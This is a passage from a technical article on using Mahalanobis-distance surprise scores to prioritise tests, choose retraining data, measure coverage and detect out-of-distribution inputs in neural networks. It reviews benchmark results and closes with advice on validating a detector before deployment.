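The network predicts A for both P and T. MDSA ranks P first, although the prediction for P is almost certainly correct. The prediction for T has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, yet about 23% of class A's inputs are farther from A's mean than T is. The softmax value ranks T first because it depends on how A compares with B, which determines whether the prediction is right.

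*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* describes two kinds of evidence. An input is ambiguous when the top classes are nearly tied, and atypical when it fits the predicted class poorly. Scores based on atypicality miss errors near the boundary between classes, and scores based on ambiguity miss unusual inputs that the network classifies confidently.

The paper's method, DuFP, combines an ambiguity score with an atypicality score. It estimates each class's density around an input from the nearest training vectors. The ambiguity score compares the predicted class's density with that of the strongest competing class, and the atypicality score uses only the predicted class's density. DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods, including per-class MDSA, and came second in the other four. This suggests that distance is more useful when combined with a comparison between classes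 than on its own.

### Comparisons since 2025

APFD rewards a good order across the entire test set, but a tester who can afford to label 1% of the inputs only cares about the top of the list. *MetaSel* therefore divides the number of errors found by the largest number possible within the budget:

test relative coverage = errors found / min(budget, total errors)

If the network makes 400 errors and a tester labels 100 inputs and finds 60 of them, the result is 0.6.

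*MetaSel* trains a small network to predict errors from the class scores before and after fine-tuning, and compares this method with ten others on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers. For medium-strength corruptions, it lists the best rival method in 92 combinations of classifier and budget, with budgets from 1% to 10% of the test set. None of the three surprise scores (MDSA, LSA and DSA) was ever the best rival, though DSA did best of the three. A method that combines softmax uncertainty with disagreement among several networks was the best rival in 43 combinations, and two methods based on nearest neighbours were together best in another 42.

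*MetaSel* uses the score from the OOD detector ODIN as one of its inputs. In its preliminary experiments, each of these inputs contributed to the result. OOD scores can therefore help find errors even if ranking by them alone works poorly.

The evidence is more favourable for estimating a network's accuracy from a few labels. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested seven scores, including MDSA, on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify computer code. The tasks were to detect duplicate functionality, security vulnerabilities and technical debt. Uncertainty scores were good at finding failures early, but scores based on activations were more robust for estimating accuracy. Results varied a lot between tasks and models.

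To estimate accuracy, a tester can sample at random within bands of MDSA and weight each band's error rate by its share of the inputs. Labeling only the inputs with the highest scores would usually overstate the error rate, because errors are more common among them. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 inputs have high scores, and the tester labels 100 from that band and 100 from the rest. If the model is wrong on 20 of the first group and 2 of the second, the estimated error rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%, compared with 20% from the high band alone.

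A selection method can also find many wrong predictions but few faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, define a fault as the underlying cause of errors, so one fault can produce many errors. They group misclassified inputs into clusters and count the clusters as well as the errors. Their study compares 15 selection methods, including LSA and DSA but not MDSA, so it doesn't show how many distinct faults MDSA finds. Going by the Hyundai results, a tester who took only the highest-scoring inputs might label hundreds of night scenes that fail for the same reason.

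### Choosing data for retraining

A surprising input might be valuable for retraining even if the network already gets it right, because it may come from a region that the training data cover poorly. Kim and colleagues tested this at Hyundai with a second collection of 70,532 labelled images. They trained a base network on 16,750 of them, and then trained nine more networks from the same images plus extra ones that showed vehicles. The extra images had high scores, low scores or no selection by score, and increased the training set by 10%, 20% or 30%. These are the IoUs for vehicle bodies, where the base network scored 0.383:

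| Images added | High scores | Low scores | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.433 | 0.431 | 0.425 |
| 3,375 | 0.425 | 0.440 | 0.427 |
| 5,025 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |

High-scoring images gave the best results when the fewest images were added, low-scoring images when the middle number was added, and randomly selected images when the most were added. The results for vehicle wheels had the same pattern. Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that high-scoring images help most when a team can add only a few.

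Even that conclusion may be too strong, because each figure comes from one training run and high-scoring images beat random ones by only 0.008 in the top row. Doubling the number of high-scoring images lowered the IoU by about the same amount, which suggests differences of this size could be noise. All nine additions raised the IoU by at least 0.04 over the base network, so adding vehicle images mattered much more than their scores.

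In their 2023 study, Kim and colleagues trained the network for five more epochs on 100 adversarial or synthetic images drawn from the lowest quarter of the score range, the lower half, the lower three quarters or the full range. They repeated each retraining 20 times. They expected wider ranges to work better because the images would be more varied. The full range was best in 39 of 66 settings, compared with the 16 or 17 expected by chance, but the differences were usually small.

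The pattern also depended on the attack. With MDSA on CIFAR-10, going from the lowest quarter to the full range raised accuracy on C&W examples from 34.7% to 46.3%, but on MNIST the same change lowered accuracy on BIM-B examples from 21.8% to 14.7%. Kim and colleagues were more optimistic in their first paper but now warn against using surprise scores alone to guide retraining.

Weiss and Tonella measured how much each selection method improved accuracy over retraining on randomly chosen inputs. MDSA did best on the IMDB set with corrupted reviews. Random selection raised accuracy there from 80.28% to 81.45%, and selecting by MDSA added another 0.47 points, compared with 0.38 for the largest softmax value. On the original reviews, softmax added 0.29 points and MDSA added 0.24. On MNIST with corrupted images, softmax added 0.90 points and MDSA added 0.04. MDSA's advantage on the corrupted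 reviews is tiny, and Weiss and Tonella note that randomness in training strongly affected the retraining results.

### Measuring a test set by the intervals it fills

Surprise coverage turns the scores of a whole test set into one percentage. The tester chooses a lower bound L and an upper bound U, divides the range between them into n equal intervals, and counts those that contain at least one test score:

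coverage = intervals with at least one score / n

Suppose a test set has MDSA scores of 3, 5, 9 and 14. With ten intervals between 0 and 20, the scores fall into four intervals, so coverage is 40%. Raising the upper bound to 100 puts the first three scores in the same interval, and coverage drops to 20%.

Coverage needs an upper bound because the score can be arbitrarily large, but there is no natural choice of bound. In 2023, Kim and colleagues chose the bounds by hand and used 1,000 intervals. Their upper bound for MDSA was 2,000 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 6,000 for house numbers and CIFAR-100, and 150 and 130 for two networks that predict steering angles. Coverage figures for different networks are therefore not comparable.

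These bounds are also surprisingly high. If the activation vectors of the 128-neuron MNIST layer were Gaussian, nearly all the distances would be between 9 and 14, and the test images would fill three or four intervals, or about 60 if the distances were squared. They filled 535. Most of the coverage must therefore come from scores far outside the Gaussian range, perhaps because of heavy tails or poorly estimated covariance matrices.

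Kim and colleagues then added 1,000 adversarial examples at a time to each original test set. This table shows MDSA coverage on CIFAR-10 after each step, together with the network's accuracy on each kind of input before any retraining:

| Inputs | Coverage after adding them (%) | Accuracy on them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 31.1 | 81.88 |
| FGSM | 35.2 | 8.01 |
| BIM-A | 37.0 | 0.00 |
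| BIM-B | 72.0 | 0.00 |
| JSMA | 72.6 | 2.61 |
| C&W | 72.6 | 2.32 |

By the last step, surprise coverage had also risen from 53.5% to 82.2% on MNIST, from 44.0% to 85.2% on house numbers, and from 16.4% to 23.0% on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues take these increases as evidence that surprise coverage responds to more diverse inputs. It mostly rose with several coverage measures based on individual neurons.

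However, the size of a coverage increase is a poor guide to how many faults the added inputs expose. The network got every BIM-A and BIM-B example wrong, but the BIM-A examples raised coverage by 1.8 points and the BIM-B examples by 35. The C&W examples added roughly 977 wrong answers but no coverage, partly because they were added last, when other inputs had already filled many intervals. Coverage with fixed bounds also can't fall when a tester adds inputs, and the experiment didn't compare these increases with the effect of adding ordinary images.

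Coverage also depends on the number of tests. With 1,000 intervals, 500 tests can cover at most 50%, however well the tester chooses them. Weiss and Tonella avoided guessing the upper bound by setting it from the test set's own scores, but then adding one extreme input widens every interval and can lower coverage. They also found that ordering tests by raw surprise score often worked better than ordering them to fill new intervals.

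*FuzzInsight* (2026) includes Mahalanobis surprise coverage in a study of fuzzing, which generates test inputs automatically and uses coverage to guide the search. A fuzzer could increase this coverage just by making images stranger, so testers need to check that any failures come from valid inputs. *ADEPT* (2026), a tool that runs several test adequacy measures through one interface, supports LSA and DSA but doesn't list MDSA.

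A tester who switches from one surprise score to another may select quite different inputs. In the 2023 study, MDSA often ranked inputs much as LSA did, but its rank correlation with DSA was only 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

### What to put in a test report

Testers can use MDSA alone to claim that their tests cover a stated range of distances from the training data, measured at one layer of one network. If some of the inputs are labeled, testers can also report how the error rate changed with the score. A low score doesn't show that the network's output is correct, and neither a high score nor high coverage shows that the tests have found most of the faults.

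A reader can only interpret or reproduce the figures if the report gives these details:

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The layer, and any pooling, neuron filter or rescaling | A different choice can change which inputs look surprising |
| The grouping, and whether groups share a covariance matrix | The same input can be typical of one group and unusual for another |
| The number of training vectors in each group, the number of neurons, and how the program handles singular matrices | Small groups give inflated or meaningless distances |
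| The interval bounds, the number of intervals, the number of tests, and the share of scores outside the bounds | Changing the bounds changes the coverage |
| Results for random selection and the largest softmax value on the same inputs | MDSA may add nothing to a cheaper method |

Random selection can still serve as a baseline if the network isn't a classifier. The report should also give the number of trained networks behind the results, since retraining the same network can change the ranking.

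A useful report on a classifier might read: "We computed per-class MDSA at the last hidden layer (128 neurons), using about 5,000 training images per class. The classifier mislabeled 90 of the 500 test images with the highest MDSA, compared with 40 of a random 500 and 150 of the 500 with the lowest maximum softmax values." These invented figures would justify using MDSA instead of random selection, but softmax would be the better choice for finding errors.

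## Using the score to detect out-of-distribution inputs

A large distance is a reason to label an input during testing and to distrust the prediction in a running system, which has to act before anyone can check. The score detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs better than it detects wrong predictions, but the results depend heavily on the network and the kind of OOD input.

### What happens at runtime

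A runtime detector repeats three steps for every input:

1. Run the network once, and keep the activation vector as well as the prediction.
2. Compute the distances and reduce them to one score.
3. If the score is on the unusual side of the threshold, withhold the prediction and use a fallback, such as handing the input to a person or taking a new measurement. Otherwise, use the prediction.

The second step requires little computation. With a tied covariance, the detector can multiply the activation vector and the class means by S^(−1/2), which turns the squared Mahalanobis distance into a squared straight-line distance. For 768 neurons and 1,000 classes, this takes about 1.4 million multiplications per input, while a large image classifier needs billions to make a prediction.

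The fallback for a rejected input usually takes more time or work than using the network's output. A hospital can leave a rejected scan for a radiologist, but there is no time for a person to review a rejected video frame from a moving car. The false-alarm rate a system can tolerate therefore depends on what it does after an alarm.

### What each part of the 2018 detector added

Lee and colleagues reported the best OOD detection results of their time, but the distance alone did not produce them. Their main rival was ODIN, which divides the raw class scores by a large constant before applying softmax and also changes the input slightly. These are the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD images and a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images:

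| Detector | Detection rate (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| ODIN | 86.55 | 96.65 |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| Mahalanobis with input perturbation | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain distance scored higher than the largest softmax value but 32 points below ODIN. It is the part of the detector closest to MDSA, which uses one layer and leaves the input unchanged. The full detector's 96.42% is therefore weak evidence about how well MDSA would detect OOD inputs.

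Input perturbation nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the image look more familiar. If v is the list of pixel values and M(v) is the score, the detector computes the gradient ∇M(v), which describes how the score responds to each pixel, and then scores the altered image

v̂ = v + ε · sign(∇M(v))

where ε is a small step size. Every image gains from this, so it helps only if normal images gain more than OOD images. For a small ε, the gain is about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose a normal image scores −10 and an OOD image scores −9, so the detector ranks them the wrong way round. If ε is 0.01 and the sums are 500 and 200, the scores become −5 and −7, which is the right order.

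Lee and colleagues don't explain why normal images should gain more from perturbation, and a reviewer raised this question. The formula for the distance suggests the opposite, because the gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance. Presumably normal images still gain more because the network responds more strongly to small changes in them. Perturbation also makes the detector slower, because it needs a gradient and another run of the network, and the full detector repeats both for every layer it uses.

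### Tuning on examples of the OOD data

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 OOD images of house numbers to help choose the settings for both additions. ODIN's settings also came from OOD examples, but the plain distance has no settings to tune. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper objected that an evaluation should assume no knowledge of the OOD data, and wrote that with such knowledge, detection becomes a "typical toy problem of two class classification".

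The paper already contained a partial answer, which the reviewer found interesting and wanted made more prominent. Lee and colleagues had also tuned their detector using only normal images and adversarial versions of them, which made it much worse at detecting house numbers. ODIN's detection rate fell further, from 86.6% to 40.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 12.2% on CIFAR-100, which is below the untuned softmax baseline's 20.3%.

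Lee and colleagues write that their detector, tuned without OOD data, outperforms ODIN tuned with it. Its detection rate is higher in 15 of their 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The three exceptions, which include the CIFAR-10 example in the table, all use images of house numbers as the OOD data.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much this kind of tuning inflates results. Researchers normally check a tuned detector on new images from the OOD dataset they tuned it on. This catches a detector that has memorised images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset. Lee and Kang therefore also tuned each detector on several OOD datasets and tested it on another that it had never seen. They used 11 ImageNet classifiers and six network architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

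| What they fitted to OOD data | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| A weight for every direction of the activations | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The detector in the first row is the logarithm of the nearest-class distance minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances across classes, so it has no settings. On CIFAR-100, fitting a weight for every direction appeared to improve on this detector by almost 14 points, but the weighted version was six points worse on a new OOD dataset. On ImageNet, part of the gain from weighting remained.

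The constant in the second row is α, the weight *MahaVar* gives to the variance of the distances. When Lee and Kang chose it on a separate validation dataset, as researchers usually do, they found no inflation. A safety assessor can therefore accept a single constant chosen this way, but should ask for tests on new OOD datasets if the developers fitted anything more complex.

Lee and Kang mention the 2018 layer weights as an example of fitting to OOD data but didn't test them. The drop that Lee and colleagues measured has at least partly a different cause, because adversarial images may be a poor substitute for any real OOD dataset.

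### Rankings on small and large networks

Recent benchmarks give conflicting results for the score, mainly because they use different networks and OOD images. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 scores on small images, using a convolutional network trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on each dataset. It sorted the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their similarity to the training data, and used statistical tests to find which scores tied for best in each setting.

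The Mahalanobis distance rarely made the top group, even with activation vectors scaled to unit length. This scaling improved it in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer. On the convolutional network, scores based on raw class scores were best for near-OOD images, while geometric scores, such as the distance to the nearest decision boundary, did better for far-OOD images. On the transformer, no family of scores was clearly best for near-OOD images, but the top scores for mid- and far-OOD images mostly measured how much of an activation vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

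The results were much better on 47 ImageNet models. The unit-length version was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other, while the original version was best in 6%.

Janiak and colleagues also found good results on ImageNet, with 12 pretrained transformers and five OOD datasets. These are the average shares of OOD images that passed as normal:

| Score | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Largest raw class score | 53.0 |
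| Largest softmax value | 52.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1 |
| ViM | 38.2 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class | 37.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2 |
| Mahalanobis, nearest class, unit length | 36.0 |

ViM combines the raw class scores with the part of the activation vector outside the main directions. The plain Mahalanobis distance beat the largest softmax value on all 12 models. It beat nearest neighbours on nine and ViM on six. The 6% and the 37.2% are compatible because a score can be close to the best on most models while rarely being the best.

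Pretraining alone doesn't explain the difference between small and large benchmarks, since the transformer in the small-image benchmark was pretrained too. The training recipe also matters. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on their 56 versions of ResNet-50, and no detector was best for all of them, according to the summary in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*.

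The same study tested a rule for predicting which scores would suit a network, based on how tightly the network's classes cluster and how they line up with its last layer. The rule worked when the researchers transferred it from one convolutional network to another, but on the 47 ImageNet models it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size. There is still no reliable way to choose a detector without testing it on the network.

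### Near-OOD images remain hard

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a particularly hard near-OOD test from labelling errors in ImageNet. They started from 2,597 validation images that earlier annotators had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each image using image searches and AI-generated descriptions, and a third joined when they disagreed. The resulting test contains 655 images that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One of them, labelled as an electric ray in ImageNet, shows a fish called a Denison barb.

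A unit-length Mahalanobis score, either ordinary or relative, was the best of 21 detectors on six of the eight classifiers tested. But even the best combination of detector and classifier accepted 64.4% of the OOD images when it accepted 95% of normal ones. It beat the runner-up by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance, since each rate was measured on 655 images and has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

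That best combination used DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a Mahalanobis score that needs no class labels to activations from smaller DINOv3 models. With the medium-sized model, the score had an average AUROC of 99.0% over nine vision tasks. On the hardest task, AUROC rose with model size, from 86.4% for the small model to 92.3% for the medium one and 97.0% for the large one.

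The two results don't contradict each other, because they involve different tasks and measures, but they show that a developer can make the same kind of detector look nearly perfect or nearly useless by choosing the OOD images. On EVA02-L, another large classifier, the lowest FPR95 of any detector was 3.8 times as high on Rozumnyi and colleagues' images as on NINCO.

Similarly, the Mahalanobis distance usually works well on unfamiliar kinds of medical images but poorly on familiar kinds that show a new disease, according to *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 methods on 14 medical datasets and found that rankings from natural images did not carry over to medical images, so a hospital can't use an ImageNet ranking to choose a detector.

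### Why the network matters so much

Janiak and colleagues traced some of the differences between networks to the shape of the normal data. As mentioned earlier, detection was better when the product of two quantities was low. One of them is local dimension, the number of directions in which the activation vectors vary within a small neighbourhood. For a vector whose k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to r_k, the estimate is

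m = −1 / [ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ/r_k) ]

If the vectors locally fill a three-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of the neighbourhood multiplies the number of neighbours by about eight, and the formula gives about 3. Janiak and colleagues compute m with k = 50 and average it over the dataset.

The other quantity, |s|, measures how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. It is the steepness of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues, sorted by size. If |s| is 0.01, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before, so over 768 directions, the widest has more than 2,000 times the variance of the narrowest.

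To explain why these quantities matter, Janiak and colleagues split the squared distance into two factors:

d(x)² = ‖x − m_c‖² × W

The first factor is the squared straight-line distance from the class mean m_c. The second, W, is an average of 1/λᵢ over the directions, weighted by how much of the displacement lies along each. In the running example, with class A's own covariance, P = (−4, 0) has a squared length of 16 and a W of 1/4, so the product is 4. Q = (0, 3) has a squared length of 9 and a W of 1, so the product is 9.

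If the narrowest directions have tiny variances, a small change in direction can change W greatly. Two normal inputs equally far from their class mean may then get very different scores, which makes it harder to separate normal inputs from OOD ones. For exactly Gaussian data, W and the Euclidean distance from the mean offset each other, so the squared Mahalanobis distance has the same chi-square distribution whatever the eigenvalues are. Janiak and colleagues found that the two also tend to offset each other in real networks, but how much the scores still vary depends on the network.

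A large average difference between normal and OOD inputs therefore does not guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 image model separated normal and OOD images more strongly than another along many directions, but detected OOD images no better. Classification accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance either, since models whose accuracy differed by more than ten points could be equally good at detection.

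Janiak and colleagues also used the product to choose how strongly to rescale each network's vectors, without any OOD data. They chose the rescaling at which the product had its clearest turning point, which was a maximum for some networks and a minimum for others. This lowered the average FPR95 from 36.0% with unit-length vectors to 35.3%. The product can be a sign that a network is a bad match for the score, but it can't replace a test with OOD inputs.

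### A failure on brain recordings

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found a case where the Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained one network to tell normal from abnormal EEG recordings and another to diagnose dementia. They then altered the test recordings to simulate problems that can occur in practice, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order or using the wrong filter.

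The Mahalanobis score was the standard one, with a tied covariance and the nearest class. SITN, the best detector overall, uses a separate generative model. It converts each recording back into the random noise from which the model would have generated it, and checks whether that noise looks Gaussian. These are the AUROCs, in percent, for the first network, with the mildest and strongest version of each change:

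| Change to the recording | Mahalanobis | Largest softmax value | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate (125 Hz, 200 Hz) | 54.8, 65.4 | 51.7, 38.3 | 94.7, 98.9 |
| Shuffled electrodes (10%, all) | 58.3, 77.5 | 54.9, 52.6 | 75.4, 94.2 |
| Low frequencies removed (below 2 Hz, 8 Hz) | 34.8, 28.5 | 51.4, 44.6 | 60.4, 87.2 |
| High frequencies removed (above 45 Hz, 15 Hz) | 50.0, 54.1 | 49.9, 51.1 | 82.2, 99.0 |

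The Mahalanobis distance did best on this network, at 85.1%, when all voltages were measured against a single electrode at the top of the head instead of the average of all electrodes. In the tests of sampling rate, electrode order and reference electrode, it beat all four competing softmax- and activation-based methods here. On the dementia network, one of those methods did slightly better for two of the three sampling rates. SITN beat the Mahalanobis distance in every test on both networks.

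When the researchers removed low frequencies, the altered recordings scored as more normal than the originals, and the effect grew as they removed more. On the dementia network, AUROC fell to 15.3%. Bomatter and Gouk don't explain this, but removing low frequencies may weaken the signal, which would shorten the activation vectors and move them towards the class means. Short vectors cause a similar problem in image classifiers, so scaling the vectors to unit length might help, although the study didn't test this.

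As with the digit classifier, reversing the sign of the score would only shift the problem to other inputs, such as those from the single reference electrode, where the dementia network's AUROC would fall from 92.5% to 7.5%.

Bomatter and Gouk also measured whether detection prevented wrong diagnoses. The first network was right on 80.5% of the original recordings. When they added an equal number with the wrong sampling rate of 200 Hz, accuracy fell to 67.5%, which implies 54.5% on the altered recordings, close to chance. With SITN rejecting suspicious inputs, accuracy returned to 80.7% and the system gave a diagnosis for 49.5% of the recordings, so it rejected nearly all the altered recordings and kept nearly all the others.

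Rejecting inputs with low softmax values raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On the original recordings alone, however, softmax raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%, while SITN raised it only to 80.8%. Using both gave 84.1% with or without the altered recordings. An OOD detector and a detector of uncertain predictions can therefore complement each other. SITN needs more computation than a distance because it takes 100 steps through the generative model for each recording.

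### A success on liver tissue

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, had far better results on microscope images of mouse liver tissue, which drug researchers examine for signs of poisoning. The training data covered healthy tissue and eight common kinds of damage, and the task was to label every pixel with one of these classes or flag it as unknown. The near-OOD test case was apoptosis, in which single cells die, and the far-OOD case was processing artifacts such as folds and blur. Both were held back from training.

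Their detector scales the activation vectors to unit length and uses a tied covariance. Like MDSA, it measures the distance to the predicted class. Each class has its own threshold, because the distances for healthy tissue and the various kinds of damage have very different ranges. These are the results for the Mahalanobis distance and three of the six rival methods, all with separate thresholds, as percentages of pixels:

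| Method | Damage or artifacts labelled healthy | Unknown categories labelled healthy | Unknown categories flagged as unknown | False alarms on healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.16 | 0.11 | 89.38 | 0.35 |
| Energy score | 2.38 | 20.69 | 59.81 | 0.28 |
| One-class SVM | 2.68 | 24.27 | 43.69 | 0.57 |
| Largest softmax value | 3.32 | 30.05 | 32.47 | 0.33 |

The first column averages over all known and unknown categories. The one-class SVM learns a boundary around the normal data. The most dangerous error in a drug study is to classify an unknown category as healthy tissue, and the Mahalanobis distance almost never made it. When it failed to flag an unknown category, it nearly always assigned the tissue to some other kind of damage, so a pathologist would still look at it.

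Separate thresholds made the output more informative but hardly changed the rate of missed damage. The detector flagged 28.08% of known damage as unknown with one threshold for all classes and 3.64% with separate thresholds, but the share of unknown pixels that it labelled as known damage rose from 0.69% to 10.51%.

The test of unknown damage covers about 1.1 million pixels, but they come from only 78 marked regions, and detection tends to succeed or fail on neighbouring pixels together. The results are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest. The two held-out categories also can't represent every rare kind of damage.

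Even at the low false-alarm rate of 0.35%, the detector wrongly flags about 1.8 million of the roughly 510 million pixels in a square centimetre of tissue at this resolution, an area of 0.35 square millimetres. On six slides from untreated animals, most false alarms were at the edges of the tissue or were tiny specks, which a simple filter could remove. The detector also flagged healthy cells with little stored sugar, because most of the healthy training tissue was rich in it.

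### How to validate a detector before deployment

A safety assessor should test the complete system, with the network, threshold and fallback that it will have in use.

The assessor needs to collect at least three kinds of OOD input, following Gutbrod and colleagues. For a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, they used scans of the same conditions from a different scanner, brain scans showing strokes or tumours, and scans of the heart and abdomen. Scans from a different scanner matter even though the labels still apply, because the network may no longer be accurate on them.

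Near-OOD sets need to be checked by hand because they can contain normal inputs. Earlier annotators had judged that 474 ImageNet images belonged to no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found an object from one of the classes in 197 of them. If 10% of an OOD set is really normal, a detector that rejects every true OOD input and accepts 95% of normal inputs will still appear to miss 9.5% of the set.

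Where possible, the assessor should also alter normal inputs by several different amounts, as Bomatter and Gouk did. The assessor can then compare each altered input with its original to measure how the change affects the score and the prediction. At least one OOD source should stay hidden from the developers until all settings are final.

An evaluation of a detector should compare it with simple alternatives, including at least the largest softmax value, a nearest-neighbour score and the plain Mahalanobis distance. It should also include a detector based on a generative model of the inputs if the developers can train one. For a known problem, a direct check of the input may work better than all of these. For example, software can read a recording's sampling rate directly from the file.

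**Report every disturbance separately.** An average would have hidden the failure on EEG recordings. For each kind and strength of disturbance, the assessor should report:

- the network's accuracy without a detector
- the AUROC, and the detection rate at the threshold the system will use
- the share of inputs that the system still answers, and its accuracy on them
- the number of independent patients, devices or places behind the figures.

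The number of OOD inputs in the test limits how low a miss rate it can establish. If a detector misses none of n independent OOD inputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Thirty inputs without a miss are therefore compatible with a miss rate of 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 inputs without a miss.

The assessor should also estimate how many errors will remain in normal use. Let q be the share of inputs that belong to no known class, t the detection rate for them, f the false-alarm rate and e the network's error rate on normal inputs. If false alarms are unrelated to errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is

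[ (1 − q)(1 − f)e + q(1 − t) ] / [ (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − t) ]

Suppose q is 1%, f is 5%, e is 10%, and t is 35.6%, the best result on Rozumnyi and colleagues' images. The error rate is 10.6%, compared with 10.9% without a detector, and the system rejects about 5.3% of its inputs. This small reduction may not justify the alarms unless errors on OOD inputs are much more dangerous than ordinary errors.

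**Decide in advance what would stop deployment.** These results should do so until the developers fix the problem or add another safeguard:

| Result | Reason |
|---|---|
| A foreseeable disturbance makes the network unreliable, and the detector accepts most of the affected inputs | The system will act on predictions it should reject |
| AUROC is clearly below 50% for such a disturbance | Affected inputs look more normal than ordinary ones, so a stricter threshold would mostly reject good inputs |
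| Detection is much worse on the hidden OOD source | The developers may have tuned the detector to recognise particular datasets |
| The threshold needed for adequate detection produces more alarms than the fallback can handle | People will ignore the alarms or switch the detector off |

An attacker who knows the detector can look for inputs that the network gets wrong but that score as in-distribution, so a system that passes these tests can still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

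Under these rules, the EEG detector would fail if the filter that removes low frequencies also makes the diagnoses unreliable. The hospital could keep the score, add a check that measures each recording's low-frequency content, and repeat the test with both safeguards. It would also have to repeat the test after retraining the network, because new weights change the activation vectors and invalidate the old means, covariance matrix and threshold.
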